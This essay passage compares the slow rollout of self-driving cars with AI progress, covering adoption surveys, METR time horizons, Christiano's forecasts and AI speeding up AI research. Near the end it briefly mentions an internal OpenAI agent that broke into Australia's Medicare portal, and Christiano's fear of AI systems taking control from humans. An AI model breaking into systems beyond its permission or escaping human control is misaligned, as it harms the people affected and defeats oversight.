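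The computer inside the car is an exception, because it may have slowed progress on the software itself. The driving model has to run on board, since a car cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre or risk losing contact with it. Tesla's 2019 driving chip drew about 36 watts, so over ten hours it would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. If power use rose in proportion to the size of the model, a model ten times as large would use about 7% of the battery over the same ten hours, and one a hundred times as large would use about two thirds. Carmakers therefore had much less room to make their models bigger, which is largely how companies improved chatbots.

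This limit has loosened since then because chips have become more efficient and engineers can train a small model to imitate a large one. It still applies to a robot that has to catch a falling glass, but it never applied to an AI that drafts contracts in a data centre.

A related argument is that self-driving progressed slowly because it relied on an outdated way of building AI. Older driving systems used handwritten rules to join separate modules that found objects in the sensor data, predicted where they would move, and chose a path. Large general models instead learn most of what they do in one training process. On this view, the older systems' struggles are weak evidence about how quickly general models will become reliable.

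But engineers had good reasons for using modules. *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* discusses a 2023 crash between a Cruise robotaxi and an emergency vehicle. Cruise's engineers could find out exactly when the car had detected the other vehicle and which planning module it had switched to. The essay argues that a modular design may be the only way to make steady engineering progress. A bank or hospital that has to explain an AI's mistake will want a similar record, and may accept a less capable system to get it.

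Products built on general models also need a lot of conventional engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media recommendation systems, where the code around the models can run to a million lines. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, objects that AI now writes such code, including about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is a good answer about the cost of writing the code, but a weaker one about the time a company needs to find out whether the finished product works.

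The argument from older methods does justify subtracting some years from Google's timeline, though nobody can say how many. Google spent part of that time waiting for techniques that new AI products have from the start.

### Available to everyone, used for some things

The clearest difference between cars and software is availability. Anyone with an internet connection can try a new chatbot on the day of its release, whereas most Americans still cannot hail a robotaxi where they live. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption means use, not availability, and that people take time to change how they work. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

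Newer figures are higher. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports quarterly survey results up to the second quarter of 2026. These results use a different measure, so they are safer to compare with one another than with the older range.

| Generative AI at work, United States | Around the third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
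| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Assisted hours grew by about half in a little under two years. Workers reported saving about 23 minutes per assisted hour at the start and 21 at the end, even though the models improved enormously in between. These are the workers' own estimates, so the small drop may mean nothing, but they show no large increase in time saved per assisted hour.

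The share of work hours that AI assists is about a thousand times Waymo's share of American driving, but comparing the two figures makes office AI look further ahead of robotaxis than it is. AI-assisted work still involves a worker, so its closest equivalent on the road is Level 2 driver assistance, whereas Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel.

"AI is Not Normal Technology" objects that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably miss the heaviest users too. The objection is fair, and the true figures are likely to be higher. The essay also argues that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. That is right if the question is what AI can do, but anyone forecasting deployment has to predict what institutions will do.

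In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But no task had a usage rate above 70% among the people who did it, so people with nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI. Use was lowest in manual work and in work with people or equipment, and Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may limit use where care or safety is involved.

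They also checked earlier researchers' scores of how much AI could affect each occupation. Each score predicted between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores implied, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, even though their jobs involve no hardware and seldom put anyone in danger.

Programming should be the best case for fast diffusion, since programmers like new tools and can test the results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The full set of tools, up to agents that work unattended, raised the number of code changes by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished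 software by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues think that people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and decide to release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let *A* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human review, both starting at 1 and equally important. With that elasticity, output is

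*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8 (the 180% increase) and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Under these assumptions, further improvements in code generation would add almost nothing to output until reviewing also speeds up.

The study also found more new apps in major app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. And a 30% rise in releases would be very large in most industries. Still, these developers had excellent tools and did not have to build cars, yet most of the extra speed never reached users. If companies come to trust AI with the reviewing as well, this bottleneck could disappear quickly, but that trust depends on reliability, the same problem that delayed self-driving cars.

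### Which jobs resemble driving

Other jobs differ from driving in different ways. Household robots share most of driving's difficulties, and coding shares the fewest. Prescribing needs a licence but no fleet. Customer service looks easy in every respect except that an agent can do harm while learning from its own errors. The ratings below are rough judgements, and they can vary as much within a job as between jobs.

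| Use of AI | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Licensing | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Low in a draft, potentially huge on a live system | Good where tests exist, poor for security holes | Almost none | Data centres only |
| Customer service | Usually a refund or an angry customer | Fair: customers report some errors but not all | Little, outside fields such as finance | Data centres only |
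| Medical prescribing | Small for acne cream, possibly fatal for other drugs | A doctor can review each case, but harm may appear late | Heavy | Data centres and the patient's phone |
| Household robots | From a broken plate to a fire or an injured child | Failures are visible, but every home is different | Little, though product safety law applies | One robot per home |

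## What the comparison implies for AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability or effect. Some people conclude from driverless cars that new AI abilities will arrive late, because driving software took so long to become good enough. Others conclude that existing abilities will spread slowly, because robotaxis still do so little of the driving. Either conclusion could be right without the other. For example, next year a laboratory could build an AI that outperforms every accountant, and most accountants could still have their jobs ten years later.

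### Should driving come before general AI?

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who once had high hopes for Tesla's approach, argued in 2023 that the absence of a Level 5 car from any company was evidence against AGI by 2030 or 2035. Bouchard reasoned that driving seems narrow enough not to need AGI, so AI should master it early on the way from video games to everything else. By late 2025, Bouchard saw "no plausible reason" for driving to remain unsolved if AGI was imminent.

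Bouchard cited the small size of Waymo's fleet as part of the evidence that driving was unsolved. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but seven years later it had only about 2,000 cars in service. Manufacturers could evidently have supplied more, so Waymo must have had a reason other than supply to hold back. The inference was sound in 2025, though Waymo has since doubled its fleet and Tesla has begun driverless service, which Bouchard did not expect.

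As Brooks argued, AGI by definition cannot come before driverless cars that work everywhere, which do not yet exist. But forecasters cannot infer from this how long AGI will take to follow such cars. Driving could be among the last skills that AI masters, so the gap could be short.

Moravec's paradox is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines often find perception and movement harder than reasoning. Seeing and reacting evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Algebra looks hard because hardly anyone is born good at it. Christiano made this point in 2023 when he wrote that driving could easily be at least as hard for AI as engineering or science.

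The events of 2026 fit the paradox well. AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades and took over much of the programming at the companies that make them, while Waymo still had to open its service one city at a time. Anyone who expected neither advance until Level 5 cars arrived would have been badly surprised.

Bouchard has a better argument than the one about order. Driving software struggles with rare situations because current methods need many examples to learn from, and office work has rare situations too. This implies that AI will do well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are scarce, which is roughly what has happened, but it doesn't imply any particular date.

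### How fast different skills improve

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares the pace of AI progress in driving with the pace in other domains. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a person. Driving isn't divided into separate tasks, so METR counts an hour without a disengagement (a moment when a human takes over from the software) as success at an hour-long task.

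The data came from Tesla owners who report their disengagements to a volunteer website. METR converted miles to hours by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at random and the average time between them is *T*, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*T*). This chance is one half when *t* = *T* ln 2, or about 0.69*T*.

Fortune (2025) reported that in mid-2025 the website showed about 340 miles between critical disengagements, the ones that matter for safety. Assuming equal city and highway mileage, that is eight and a half hours of driving, which gives a time horizon of nearly six hours. METR's figures for software and reasoning at the time were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Tesla's software was therefore ahead of the best programming AI on this scale, but it still needed a driver watching the road.

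The bar for driving is much higher. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a June 2026 blog analysis of the same website, estimates that Waymo drove about 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. By METR's method, that is a horizon of nearly 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

Driving also improved more slowly. Each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.3 doublings of the horizon, because 2^3.3 is about 10.

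| Skill | Time for the horizon to double | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's driving, METR, July 2025 | About 20 months | About 5.5 years |
| Tesla's driving, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, June 2026 | About 12 months | About 3.2 years |
| Software and reasoning, METR, July 2025 | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |

The conversion slightly overstates how fast software improves. In METR's tests, doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 rather than 2, so adding a nine takes closer to 3.8 doublings, or 8 to 23 months. That is still several times faster than Tesla's pace in the same study. Karpathy's recollection of two or three nines in five years at Tesla implies a faster pace than METR found for Tesla, but the periods overlap only briefly, since he left in 2022 and the owners' records begin shortly before that.

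The true difference between driving and software is probably smaller than the table shows. The table omits Waymo because it does not publish the data, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. The software figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. These are easier than real work, and companies can train on similar problems cheaply. Tesla's owners are also volunteers who may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well.

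The newer Tesla estimate also has problems. It shows about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026, against 395 for the main version of the year before, but the trend rests on six data points and gives the latest ones the most weight. It also conflicts with crash reports. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed from January to September while Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use, and finds that crashes rose faster than miles. However, Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and harder city driving grew from 36% to 42% of the miles, which may explain some of the increase. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, which would raise crashes even as disengagements fell.

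AI models have become too capable for existing software tests to measure reliably. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

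Models are also dependable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. On METR's average curve, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about five minutes. This estimate is rough because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks to measure.

However, failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks that take a person about two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that can tell in advance which tasks the model does reliably can hand those over without waiting for another tenfold drop in the failure rate, much as Waymo avoids roads its cars cannot handle.

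AI's time horizons appear to be shorter on real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every four months, as they do on benchmarks, they would be about 20 months behind. Naam finds that they grew more slowly than that between June and October, in which case the lag is growing.

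### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail a self-driving car by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he met disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%, and by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. He lost, because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

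He concluded that he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, given what he knew then. He thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology was close enough that a little more progress could have made the date much earlier.

In 2023 he made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half more years, or about the start of 2026, for when the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest American cities. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 14 cities by early September, so it passed ten between those dates. His median was therefore too early by perhaps two to eight months, or slightly more if cities with waiting lists or outside the largest fifty do not count. He also said he would bet at even odds that it would happen by July 2028, and he would almost certainly have won.

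Self-driving cars took a little over ten years from his first bet to reach ten cities, instead of seven. Stretching a five-year AI forecast by the same factor would make it about seven and a half years, which is a real correction but still a short timeline.

Christiano changed his views only modestly after losing the bets, and a simple calculation shows why that is reasonable. Suppose he had thought an optimistic outlook that gave the cars a 60% chance and a sceptical one that gave them 20% were equally likely. The chance of losing such a bet would be 40% under the optimistic outlook and 80% under the sceptical one, so a loss would make the sceptical outlook twice as likely as the optimistic one. Losing the other bets adds little evidence, because they all depended on the same event.

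People who worked on self-driving cars had told him that his odds for that technology were too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought his odds for AI were too low. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts would have. He said that the comparison with self-driving cars had lowered his odds, but not below 30%.

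By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which he warned of a high risk that AI systems would take control from humans within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slowed down.

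Superintelligence is a higher bar than transformative AI, so his estimate has risen by more than the difference between the numbers. He attributed his alarm to the previous three to six months of AI progress. One forecaster's change of mind proves little about the future, but it does show that the history of cars hardly mattered to him once he had direct evidence about AI research.

### AI that works on AI

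Much of that evidence comes from inside AI companies, where slow diffusion is far less of an obstacle. A laboratory that uses its own AI to build the next one does not need a licence, a fleet of cars or millions of willing customers. It can also tolerate failure better than a taxi company can. If nine out of ten experiments fail, it has wasted some computing time and can still use the tenth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct evidence so far. Capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most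 informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra assumes that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour and to the square root of the computing power used for experiments. Tripling that progress with the same computing power would take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for easy ideas running out, she estimates roughly ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported.

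Her result depends on how well extra labour can make up for limited computing power. If the two substituted as poorly as AI-written code and human review do in Demirer and colleagues' estimate, no amount of labour could raise research output by more than 26%. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling already rules out the strongest views of this kind, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

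In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt these forecasts, which extend a very recent trend. The number of cities with robotaxis doesn't cast the same doubt, because none of the steps the forecasters describe requires AI to spread beyond a few companies.

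### Superhuman AI before human-level AI has spread

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI will spread slowly but still expects drastic change. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it even odds of arriving by 2034. His median estimates are ten years from AGI until AI does half of those jobs, and four years from AGI until AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. So in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI arrives while human-level AI is still spreading.

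"Most" here means a modest majority. He gives each delay a wide range, with a one in four chance that AI takes over half the jobs within three years and a one in four chance that superhuman AI takes more than ten years to arrive. If the delays were independent and had roughly the skewed shape his figures suggest, superhuman AI would come first about two times in three.

He bases his ten-year estimate on personal computers, which took about twenty years to go from invaluable to common in most jobs. He halves that because AI has spread faster so far. He adds that the delay could be shorter still if an AGI did much of its own installation and staff training. He considers regulation the best argument for a longer delay, but notes that it has held Waymo back by only about five years. Regulation may not explain even that whole delay, given how far Texas lagged behind California.

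We cannot yet get a better figure than his from driverless cars. The equivalent delay for driving would start when a car could do 90% of all driving, and arguably no car can. Waymo's slow growth so far reflects both the time engineers needed to extend the technology and the time customers and cities needed to accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reply that even arbitrarily fast improvement in AI methods would not imply sudden change, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Their example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors and generators did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to get much out of them, however good the generators were.

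They also doubt that research itself can speed up without limit. The number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and new ideas are less likely to catch on in crowded fields. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which society will not let AI companies run as fast as they like. They expected automated AI research to increase gradually rather than suddenly. The doubling at Anthropic was faster than "gradual" suggests, though one year at one company is not enough to show that they were wrong.

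Their reply is convincing about AI's benefits. A superhuman AI in a data centre can't cure anyone until someone tests the drug, or do a company's accounts until the company hands them over. The reply is weaker on risks, because a system can do harm before it is widely deployed. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system. Christiano fears a much larger version of the same problem, in which a system trained entirely inside a data centre becomes too capable for people to control. If that can happen, slow deployment like that of robotaxis would not prevent it. The slow spread of robotaxis is still a good reason to expect most workplaces to change more slowly than the laboratories do.
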